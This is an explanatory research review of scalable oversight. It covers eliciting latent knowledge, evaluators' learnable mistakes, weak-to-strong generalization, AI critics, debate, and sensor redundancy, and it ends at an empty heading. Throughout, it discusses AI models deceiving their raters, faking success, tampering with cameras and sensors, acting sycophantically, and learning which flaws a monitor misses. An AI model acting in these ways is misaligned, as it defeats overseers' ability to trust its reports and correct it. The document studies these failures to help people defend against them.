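| What happens | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Still there | Still there | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Gone | Gone | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | Gone | Gone | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | Gone | Still there | No |

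Both reporters get the first three cases right, so training gives them the same score. They differ only on the last case, which people would label wrongly. If such cases get into the training data anyway, the translator scores lower than the simulator. With 1,000 questions, 10 of them mislabeled this way, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches 990.

Christiano and colleagues claim only that it is not obvious whether training would find the simulator or the alternative. A language model first learns to predict what people write, which could also favor either outcome. Christiano and colleagues think such models may reason mostly in human concepts, but may also become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities. It would then become increasingly unclear whether the models use words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say.

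Developers could look for cases where they know the truth but an ordinary observer would get it wrong. For example, one person could secretly exploit a flaw in the camera's software and then label the scene for the reporter's training. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would fail on that scene. But a reporter that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks for every flaw a person might think of, would pass and still miss tampering that no person could understand.

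### Which reporter is simpler?

If both reporters fit the data equally well, something else about training has to determine which one it produces. One option is to penalize complexity. The simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world and way of reasoning, while the translator only has to define the person's concepts in the predictor's terms. For a small predictor, the translator may well be simpler.

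However, the simulator's complexity depends only on the person, while the translator's grows with the predictor. To use invented numbers, suppose that simulating a person takes 1,000 units of description, while translation takes 100 units for a small predictor and doubles each time the predictor becomes ten times larger. After three such increases the translator needs 800 units, and after four it needs 1,600, so the penalty now favors the simulator. For example, counting the people in a room is harder to define for a predictor that tracks atoms than for one that tracks solid objects.

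A penalty on computing time may work better. The translator can reuse the difficult reasoning the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the video. The translator's advantage could grow along with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of training questions would make it large enough for the penalty to work, though the questions would have to be hard for the simulator.

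They also considered penalizing a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculations, when the video is ready. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. But a thief might first rig the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and only then decide whether to steal it. The predictor could then work out what people will believe before it works out whether the theft takes place, so the dishonest reporter could answer first.

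### Two ideas that won prizes

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano worked, offered prizes for ways to make training find the translator, a problem it called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000 (ARC, *ELK prize results*, 2022). To win, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had already published. For each winning idea, ARC then described a new situation in which it could fail.

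One winning idea was to require the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. Raising the screen takes a second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, and the translator gives the same answer for both. The simulator reports a theft for the first nine attempts and then abruptly reports that the diamond is safe. A penalty for abrupt changes would therefore favor the translator.

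It is hard to measure how much the world has changed. Comparing the predictor's internal states, the obvious method, can fail because a small internal change can represent a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" to one reverses its meaning. An honest translator would then have to change its answer abruptly and would be penalized for it. ARC had not found a definition of smoothness that avoided this problem.

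Another winning idea addresses the growth of the translator by training a series of predictors, from simple to powerful, with a reporter for each. Developers would penalize only the difference between one reporter and the next. For the simplest predictor, translation is probably the easiest way to answer. Updating the translator for each later predictor should take a small change, while switching to a simulator would take a large one. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers similarly believe that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest, because staying honest requires only small updates.

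This fails if the predictor learns a second, very different way of predicting. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. A predictor can follow every cell, or it can follow "gliders", which are patterns that travel across the grid. Even if the predictor uses the new method only slightly at first, an honest reporter needs a new dictionary for it. If that dictionary is more complicated than a simulator, adding a simulator for the new method is the smaller change. The reporter would then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

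ARC was looking for a method that could not fail, but a developer who only wanted good odds could reasonably try either idea. Another proposal compresses the predictor's internal state before the reporter sees it. ARC expected that in practice this training would produce something like translation in some places and imitation of people in others.

### A theorem about learnable mistakes

Most of ARC's analysis assumes that the people who label the training data make no mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers what happens if they do. It shows that training can't separate honesty from simulation when the labels contain no mistakes. If the labelers make mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable AI in the paper's model is dishonest.

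In the model, an agent answers a question about something the evaluator can't observe. The answer is honest if the agent considers it the most probable one. For example, a football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% success rate is honest even when a call turns out to be wrong. The evaluator makes its own best guess and gives the agent 1 point for matching it and 0 otherwise. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer the evaluator is most likely to consider true. It is the same as the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

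Let $Y$ be the truth, $E$ the evaluator's verdict and $o$ what the agent observes. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, for some question in training,

$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid o) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid o)$$

This means the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from what is most likely true, given what the agent can see. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the diamond is gone and 80% sure that the evaluator will say it is still there. Answering "gone" then earns 0.2 points on average and answering "still there" earns 0.8, so the agent has to give an answer it considers false to get the best possible score.

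Many mistakes do not meet this definition, which requires the wrong verdict to be more likely than the right one. If an evaluator errs at random on 10% of yes-or-no questions, an agent that knows the truth still averages 0.9 by telling it. If the agent can recognize a type of question on which the evaluator errs 30% of the time, telling the truth still averages 0.7 on those questions, while lying averages 0.3. Raters would make mistakes that meet the definition if they usually preferred flattery on a recognizable kind of question, but not if they were merely careless.

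The proof takes only a few lines because most of the result follows from the definition of a "robustly capable" agent. Such an agent gets the highest possible average score, even when its circumstances change. Richens and Everitt had already proved that an agent that does this well across enough changes must have learned an accurate model of the world's causes and effects, so it can't be giving the evaluator's wrong answer out of ignorance.

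Real training falls short of this standard, so a rating mistake that comes up once in a million questions may never affect what the model learns. The theorem applies much better to common, predictable mistakes, and research on sycophancy suggests that real raters make some of these.

The proof shows only that the agent is dishonest on the training questions where learnable mistakes occur. An agent could copy the evaluator's mistakes on those questions, answer honestly on all others, and still get a perfect training score. Concluding that it would simulate the evaluator everywhere requires assuming that it keeps pursuing the training score in new situations, which is the assumption Turner objects to.

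Other assumptions concern the setting. The agent and the evaluator must divide the world into the same facts, which removes the translation problem that makes ARC's examples hard. The agent makes one decision, and its answer must affect only its score. These conditions fit a question-answering system better than an agent whose reports lead people to act. The evaluator, however, correctly understands how the world works and errs only because of what it can't see. Real evaluators also misunderstand things, which gives an AI more mistakes to learn.

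The result for a flawless evaluator applies only if training does not favor one agent over another when both score equally well. It shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. Penalties that depend on how a model works internally could make training favor one of these agents, so the theorem does not rule them out as a solution. But a developer has to know what to penalize. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* points out a huge gap between having all the numbers inside a network and understanding what it does, and says that research on closing this gap is slow.

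### Students that outperform their teachers

Training can go better in practice than the theorem suggests. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained larger language models on the answers of smaller ones, which stood in for human supervisors and made mistakes. A robustly capable student would have copied every mistake it could predict, but the larger models usually became more accurate than their teachers. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalization.

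To measure this, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the teacher and the student's full ability the student had closed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between teacher and ceiling. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 and an extra training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers. It did much worse at learning which chatbot responses people prefer, where ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

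Harris and colleagues also note that the student was reliably more accurate when Burns and colleagues trained it on unlabeled material related to the task before training it on the teacher's labels. This fits the idea that a model can avoid its teacher's mistakes when it already represents the right concept clearly. The students still copied some of their teachers' errors.

These experiments are good evidence that a model need not adopt every flaw in its feedback, although the models are now old. Human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, so the results may be too optimistic about human feedback. Many of a small model's mistakes are probably erratic, while people's mistakes tend to follow patterns, and a language model's training text contains a great many examples of them.

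Alex Mallen and colleagues tested whether a model that gives wrong answers still represents the right ones internally. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained simple classifiers to read the truth from a model's internal activity. When "Bob" appeared, the classifiers were better at telling true statements from false ones than the model's own answers were. The best classifier closed 89% of the gap in this ability between the model's untruthful and truthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on.

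So these models still contained the information that a direct translator would need. But the researchers had planted the errors in models that could already answer correctly. A model that learned from the start to say what people believe might store the truth in a form harder to find, or might not work it out at all.

### Telling the model how it is being judged

More recently, researchers have tried to control what a model learns from bad feedback by changing the prompt during training. In *inoculation prompting*, which two groups of researchers introduced in 2025, developers request the unwanted behavior during training and drop the request afterwards. For example, suppose every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, but the developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. If the developer tells the model to speak Spanish in the training prompts, it can learn to use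 capitals in general and Spanish only when asked.

A developer who knows that some tests reward a shortcut could tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. The model may still learn the shortcut, but it has less reason to use it without permission. This method requires the developer to know what the shortcut is.

Harris and colleagues propose a more ambitious method, *evaluation-conditioned training*, in which each training prompt describes the evaluator, including its flaws. In deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training. If the model has learned how its answers should depend on the evaluator, it may give answers that the better evaluator would rate highly.

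They tested this in two small experiments. In the first, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles that each had one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with the slant named in the prompt. They then asked for "UNBIASED" articles, a label that had not appeared in training, and another model judged whether the answers to opposing requests were even-handed.

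In the second, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and $s$ points for agreeing with the user. The number $s$, which represented how easily the evaluator was swayed, ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and was indicated in the prompt. The researchers then tested the model with a label for an evaluator who could not be swayed.

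For comparison, they also trained models with no labels and with labels shuffled at random.

| Result | Before this training | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Rate of agreeing with wrong sums | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

Correct labels helped in both experiments. Shuffled labels did not, so the longer prompts can't explain the improvement. But in the political experiment, the original model was more even-handed than any of the trained ones, though it also refused more often. The labels prevented some of the harm from slanted examples but didn't give the model any new ability. Harris and colleagues are cautious about the size of the effect because the same family of models wrote the training articles and judged the results.

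The arithmetic results varied widely across nine repeats of the training. Six runs learned to follow the labels, while three stayed about as sycophantic as the original model. If those three still agreed with wrong sums about 47% of the time, the other six must have averaged about 9%.

Neither experiment tests what happens when every evaluator in training has the same blind spot. The political examples had slants in both directions, so "unbiased" lay between labels the model had already seen. In the arithmetic task, honesty earned more reward than agreement whenever $s$ was below 1, so the model could learn from training that strict evaluators reward the truth and only had to extend that pattern. Training provides no such examples for a theft that no evaluator noticed.

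ARC anticipated this problem in 2022, when several entrants proposed training a model on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping that it would extrapolate to the truth. ARC replied that the model might instead learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat more careful than any in the data, who would still miss some tampering. Labeling each judgment with the evaluator's quality makes such imitation harder, because the model must then also reproduce the less careful evaluators' errors. But the data would never include a label for a perfect evaluator, so the model might treat one as a typo or a sign that something was odd. Researchers could test this directly by training a model on the judgments of several evaluators who all miss the same kind of tampering, telling it accurately how they otherwise differ, and then asking it to answer as an evaluator who misses nothing would.

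## Can AI-written critiques help people catch convincing but wrong work?

Honesty may not carry over to work that people can't check, so developers can try to make more of the work checkable. One way is to have another AI model, called a critic, point out flaws in each result to the person who scores it. That person then has a chance to reject a convincing error they would otherwise have approved, so the AI being trained gains less from faking good work.

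AI-written critiques help only if the critic finds flaws that the rater would miss and the rater can tell whether the critic is right. The benefit also has to last through training, because a model trained on the assisted scores will still earn approval for work whose flaws both the critic and the rater miss.

### Why a flaw can be easier to find than to avoid

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses a logic puzzle as one of its test cases. The solver has to set each of several variables to true or false so that a list of conditions all hold. One condition might be "a is true, or f is false, or e is true". Nine variables allow 512 combinations, and the solver may have to try many of them. But a wrong answer always breaks at least one condition, so a critique only has to name one broken condition, and anyone can check the critique by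 looking up three values.

Critiques of ordinary work can simplify the rater's job in the same way. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives the example of a program that should open files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path started with those characters. According to the AI-written critique, someone could get around this check with a similarly named folder. Verifying that is much easier than deciding whether the whole program is secure, because a rater only has to think of a path such as "/safedir-old/passwords", which starts with the right characters but leads to a different folder.

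One valid criticism can be enough to reject an answer, but a critic that finds nothing hasn't shown that the answer is right. Some flaws also can't be stated as one easily checked claim. McAleese and colleagues note that a bug may be spread across many lines of a program. Saunders and colleagues point out that judging a plan to solve climate change may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change.

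### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques by imitating human-written ones. They tested whether the best model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The model wrote some of these summaries itself, and people wrote the rest, either honestly or with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot.

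Labelers, the people who judged the summaries, listed as many flaws as they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by the model.

| Result | Without the model's critiques | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
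| Labelers' criticisms of misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Labelers might have accepted whatever the model suggested, so the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge the labelers' criticisms. The share of valid criticisms (last row) barely changed with the model's help, so the labelers had found more real flaws. They still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws, and the task was fairly easy, since judging a summary took about ten minutes at most.

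Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this would always hold. They had trained the models only by imitation and did not know whether the trend would continue under reinforcement learning.

They also asked whether a model could recognize flaws that it did not state. They generated two answers and compared two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each answer, and people judged how serious the criticisms were. The model's own estimates picked better answers than its critiques did for summaries and the logic puzzle, but worse ones for addition and reading comprehension.

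For summaries, this gap did not shrink as the models got larger. That is a problem for the whole approach because a rater can act only on what the critique contains. Saunders and colleagues suggest, however, that the model might, for example, recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries often had flaws, without identifying what was wrong with this one. So the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model left out a specific flaw it had found.

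### A critic trained on planted bugs

Training a critic on people's ratings of its critiques can repeat the original problem, since a critic can earn approval with an obscure objection that sounds right. McAleese and colleagues reduced this problem by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors tried to make sure that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, already knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

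McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, with reinforcement learning. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because raters disagreed more often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers also trained separate models to detect altered code. Critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong.

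The critics also invented bugs. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both a real bug and an imaginary one. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, other contractors preferred the result to an unaided person's critique 60% of the time. These teams found about as much as CriticGPT did alone but made fewer false claims. The people contributed mainly by deleting comments, and less often added their own.

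In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Some raters may also have accepted a critique that was wrong.

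The clearest test of whether critiques improve people's verdicts found no significant benefit. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running any code. McAleese and colleagues had sampled ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to such hard problems, while the critic got only one attempt at each solution. They suspect that this imbalance explains the result. If so, finding a flaw may still be easier than producing a correct solution, but a critic needs enough computing power to benefit from that.

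The evidence that AI help improves people's verdicts is better for easier questions. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who answered test questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or people working alone.

### How much a critic lowers the share of bad approvals

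Suppose a fraction $f$ of all results are flawed. The reviewer rejects a fraction $c$ of the flawed ones (the catch rate) and wrongly rejects a fraction $a$ of the sound ones (the false-alarm rate). Among the approved results, the flawed share is then

$$\frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + (1-f)(1-a)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 programs, 300 of them flawed. The 27% and 45% catch rates come from the deliberately flawed summaries, and the other rates are invented.

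| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flawed programs approved | Sound programs approved | Flawed share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Person alone | 27% | 5% | 219 | 665 | 24.8% |
| Person with a critic | 45% | 10% | 165 | 630 | 20.8% |
| Person with an overcritical critic | 45% | 50% | 165 | 350 | 32% |
| Person with an excellent critic | 90% | 10% | 30 | 630 | 4.5% |

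Adding the critic prevents a quarter of the bad approvals, but about one in five approved programs is still flawed. With the overcritical critic, the approved programs are worse on average than if nobody had reviewed them. A review lowers the share of approved programs that are flawed only if the catch rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. With a catch rate of 45%, the critic improves on the person alone only if the false-alarm rate stays below about 28%.

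A critic also reduces how much training rewards faking. In the earlier model of penalties and detection, an undetected fake earns 1 point, a caught one loses 1, and admitting failure earns 0. Raising the catch rate from 27% to 45% lowers the average score of a fake from 0.46 to 0.10. After a failure, faking success still scores higher on average than admitting it, but by much less. The penalty for caught fakes needed to remove the incentive falls from 2.7 points to 1.2.

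False alarms weaken training because they penalize honest successes. If work earns 1 point when it passes and loses $k$ points when the critic flags it, a real success outscores a fake one by $(c-a)(1+k)$ points on average, where $c$ is the share of fake successes flagged and $a$ is the share of real ones flagged. A critic that raises both rates by the same amount therefore gives the model no stronger reason to do the task properly.

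### Two debaters and a judge

Another way to check an AI critic is to let a second AI answer it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. If debate works as hoped, the best strategy will be to tell the truth persuasively.

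*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Over three rounds, the debaters could quote passages, and a tool marked each quotation that appeared in the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

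| Help the judge received | Human judges' accuracy | AI judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The researchers then made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model predicted a judge would like best. With a single adviser, this made the AI judges less accurate, because the adviser's wrong arguments improved more than its right ones. With two debaters, where an opponent could expose a bad argument, it made the judges more accurate. However, choosing the best of several arguments optimizes for approval much less strongly than training a model to win.

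Human judges in the debates were also right more often than their confidence implied. In debates where they only read the transcript, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. A developer could train on these confident answers and discard the rest, but would get no feedback on the questions that people found hardest to judge.

Khan and colleagues point out that without the verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. The main difference between the debaters and the judges was that the debaters had read the story. A powerful AI may instead see the same evidence as a person and understand it better.

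Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with language models as the judges. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate made the judge more accurate than answering alone. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, debate helped little or not at all. This second case is closer to the situation that worries people about advanced AI, so the result is an important limit on the earlier success.

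Debate did better than a single adviser on every task. In another version, the AI chose which answer to defend. A single adviser convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer, so training on those verdicts would have rewarded its mistakes as much as its correct answers. In debate, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected right choices slightly more often. Kenton and colleagues did not use debate to train a model, and they caution that the judges may have had little practice at judging debates.

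An honest debater may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to show where. In 2020, Beth Barnes, Christiano and others called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can give a long argument in which every step looks plausible, and if the honest one can't find the step that fails, the judge has no single claim to check.

### Does persuasion favor the true side?

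More recent AI systems are very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters who had competed at world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practiced for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

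The AI's advantage seemed to come from providing more information, faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Earlier experiments support this explanation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that the number of facts in an AI's messages mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored the messages to the reader.

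Such systems may still be less persuasive when they are wrong. Oversight depends on how much better an AI argues for the truth than for a falsehood, and that gap could exist even in a system that outperforms every human at both. In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, greater persuasiveness favored the truth, but with a lone adviser it favored falsehood.

The speed and volume of information could still make a judge's work harder. Suppose an argument contains one false claim and the judge has time to check three claims chosen at random. The judge has a 30% chance of checking the false one if the argument makes 10 claims, but only a 10% chance if it makes 30. A critic could improve those odds by pointing to the false claim, but a dishonest critic could just as easily point to harmless ones.

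The rules of the exchange therefore matter. Khan and colleagues gave the debaters and the lone adviser the same total number of words, partly because AI judges tend to favor longer answers. The results with human experts suggest that word limits could also help people handle a persuasive AI. But too strict a limit would keep the honest side from explaining itself.

### When the overseer is much weaker

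A critic that is good enough today may fail against a more capable model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly this happens by treating oversight as a contest between an overseer and the system it oversees. They gave each side its own Elo rating, used in chess to predict who will win, and studied how these ratings depended on general ability in four games, including debate and a game about hidden backdoors in code.

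In their model, each rating rises with general ability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a system is too weak to play the game, and on the upper one, greater ability no longer helps. A more capable system therefore isn't always harder to oversee. If the system has reached its upper plateau and the overseer hasn't, improving both equally can help the overseer.

Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. An example with invented numbers shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and the overseer's role gives it a 400-point advantage because flaws are easier to find than to hide. If the remaining gap at each step is $g - 400$, where $g$ is the difference in strength, the chance of success is

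$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(g-400)/400}}$$

Overseeing the final system directly succeeds 9% of the time. If the process is split into two equal steps, each succeeds 50% of the time, so both succeed 25% of the time if the steps are independent. Four steps raise this to 33%, but eight lower it to 27%. Each smaller step is more likely to succeed, but every added step is another chance to fail. Even the best number of steps can leave an unacceptable risk, as it does here.

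### A critic in daily use

AI critics are already part of ordinary software development. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained for Codex, its programming agent. By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw only short pieces of code, it can search the whole project and run programs. In tests, an earlier model found more of the serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it had this access.

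The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the reviewer's comments on code written by people. These figures, which come from the company that makes the product, suggest that many of the comments were useful. But an author may accept a mistaken comment, and the figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

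OpenAI deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because people ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. Suppose checking any comment takes a programmer 10 minutes, a correct comment saves 60, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth showing only if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being right. A check used only in training can flag more doubtful cases, and OpenAI uses separate checks there that aim to catch as many errors as possible.

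Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance a serious risk, since a team may treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. In the earlier example, people found 27% of the flaws on their own. If they stopped looking and relied on a critic that caught only 20%, they would catch fewer flaws than they did without it.

### Flaws that both the critic and the rater miss

An AI critic helps a human rater most when it catches flaws the rater misses. Suppose the rater catches 40% of flaws and the critic catches 60%. If their misses are independent and the rater accepts every valid criticism, together they catch 76%. If the critic catches everything the rater does, they catch only 60%. The overlap matters even more during training, because the AI being trained still gets full reward for work whose flaws neither catches.

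Developers often use the same underlying model to do the work and to criticize it. Saunders and colleagues did this so that the critic could recognize any mistake the summarizer could. That helps catch tricks the model recognizes as tricks. But training on appearances can also reinforce errors that earn approval without the model recognizing them, and a critic built on the same model is likely to miss them too.

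McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT, which was trained on planted bugs, learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. They also warn that critics may remove some human biases while adding new ones, and that a consistent new bias could make the training signal worse. A policy could learn to make the mistakes that contractors seldom planted, much as Cundy and Gleave's models moved to the lies that their detector missed.

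A critic may also leave out flaws it has detected if its reward depends on sounding right. If raters dislike difficult objections, it can score higher by listing several obvious complaints than by reporting one serious flaw that takes an hour to confirm. Training a second critic to check the first might help, but someone still has to reward the second one. In Christiano's 2021 story, the AI watchdogs fail in a similar way because people can no longer tell real warnings from bogus ones.

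The most direct test would be to train one model on unaided ratings and another on ratings made with a critic's help, then compare how often each produces flawed work. McAleese and colleagues called this the ideal evaluation but considered it too expensive. Their experiments show that critics can find more flaws in existing work, but not what happens after a model has had many chances to learn which flaws the critic overlooks.

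Keeping a reviewer out of training would give developers a more independent check. OpenAI separates its training checks from the reviewer it gives to users, mainly because they serve different purposes. As a result, Codex does not train directly against that reviewer. This independence is only partial, because Codex and the reviewer are versions of the same underlying model. It would also weaken if developers repeatedly used the reviewer's findings to decide how to train the next version.

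Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks. They compare how often the reviewer raises useful issues in Codex's code and in people's code, and so far it has been similarly effective on both. When the reviewer had less computing time, though, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. If the reviewer starts finding fewer problems in Codex's code, either the code has improved or its bugs have become harder for the reviewer to see. Planting known bugs would help show which, but only for the kinds of bugs somebody thinks to plant.

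## Do more sensors, or asking the model what it knows, close the blind spots?

A critic helps people interpret the evidence they have, but that evidence may be fake. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, even a perfect critic may find nothing wrong with the footage. Developers can add sensors, which show more of the world, or examine the AI itself, which may represent facts that no sensor shows.

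### Why several sensors are harder to fool

Suppose the vault's owner puts a scale under the diamond and a heat sensor by the door. A thief who puts a picture in front of the camera now also has to leave something of the right weight on the scale, get past the heat sensor, and make all three readings agree about what happened and when. Each extra sensor makes a consistent fake harder to produce, while an AI that really protects the diamond passes every check without extra work.

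If each of $n$ sensors exposes a fake with probability $q$, and the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is $1-(1-q)^n$. But sensors often share a weakness, such as a network that carries all their readings. If a fraction $c$ of fakes exploits that weakness and fools every sensor at once, the chance drops to

$$(1-c)\,\big[1-(1-q)^n\big]$$

With $q = 30\%$, the chance of detection is:

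| Number of sensors | Independent failures | 20% of fakes exploit a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 80% |

With the shared weakness, detection can't exceed 80%, however many sensors the owner buys. Even that limit assumes the mix of fakes stays the same. If training penalizes the fakes that people catch, those that exploit the shared weakness still earn their full reward. An AI that switches to those fakes will fool all 50 sensors every time.

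More sensors also cause more false alarms. If each sensor goes off by mistake in 1% of honest runs, ten independent sensors will produce at least one false alarm in about 10% of honest runs. The owner could ignore any alarm that only one sensor raises. This lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.4%, but it lowers detection from 97% to 85%.

The kind of sensor also matters. A new sensor closes a blind spot only if it gives different readings for outcomes that previously looked the same, so ten cameras on the same wall add little. The ambiguity theorem of Lang and colleagues sets a similar condition for new observations.

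### A sensor the AI doesn't know about

One proposal is for the owner to install a second camera on a separate circuit and keep it out of the AI's model of the vault. The second camera would then expose a plan that fakes only the first camera's picture.

This works only while the AI doesn't know about the camera. A capable system might infer that it exists, or expect a careful owner to have one. The agents in the Hugging Face attack prepared for a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. The owner can also reveal the camera without mentioning it. If they repeatedly use its footage to decide which version of the AI to keep, they will gradually select versions that look good on both cameras.

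A more ambitious version uses imaginary sensors. Developers would place a real sensor at many random positions and train the AI to predict its readings from each one. They could then ask what a sensor would show at any other position, or even describe an imaginary instrument in words, such as one that detects whether the diamond is present. But a model that can distinguish imaginary instruments from real ones may not give useful answers about the imaginary ones. If the answers have to rest on real sensors, the owner must still install many of them and hope that they are hard to fool all at once.

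### Why not just keep adding sensors?

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they caution against relying on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated system with a complex plan might fool every sensor. That possibility is enough for the approach to fail their worst-case standard.

The other reason is that they consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it. The AI would still be searching for plans that fool its owners and withholding what it knew about those plans. Surveillance grows in this way in Christiano's 2021 story.

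A company that only wants to catch today's agents can reasonably give less weight to the worst case, since a few independent checks may catch most of what those agents try. The concern about a hostile search is harder to dismiss because it applies even when the sensors catch every fake. Once a sensor breaks, the plans it used to rule out score well again.

This is why Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor whether the camera can be trusted. If it answered "no", the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

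### Learning from fakes that fail

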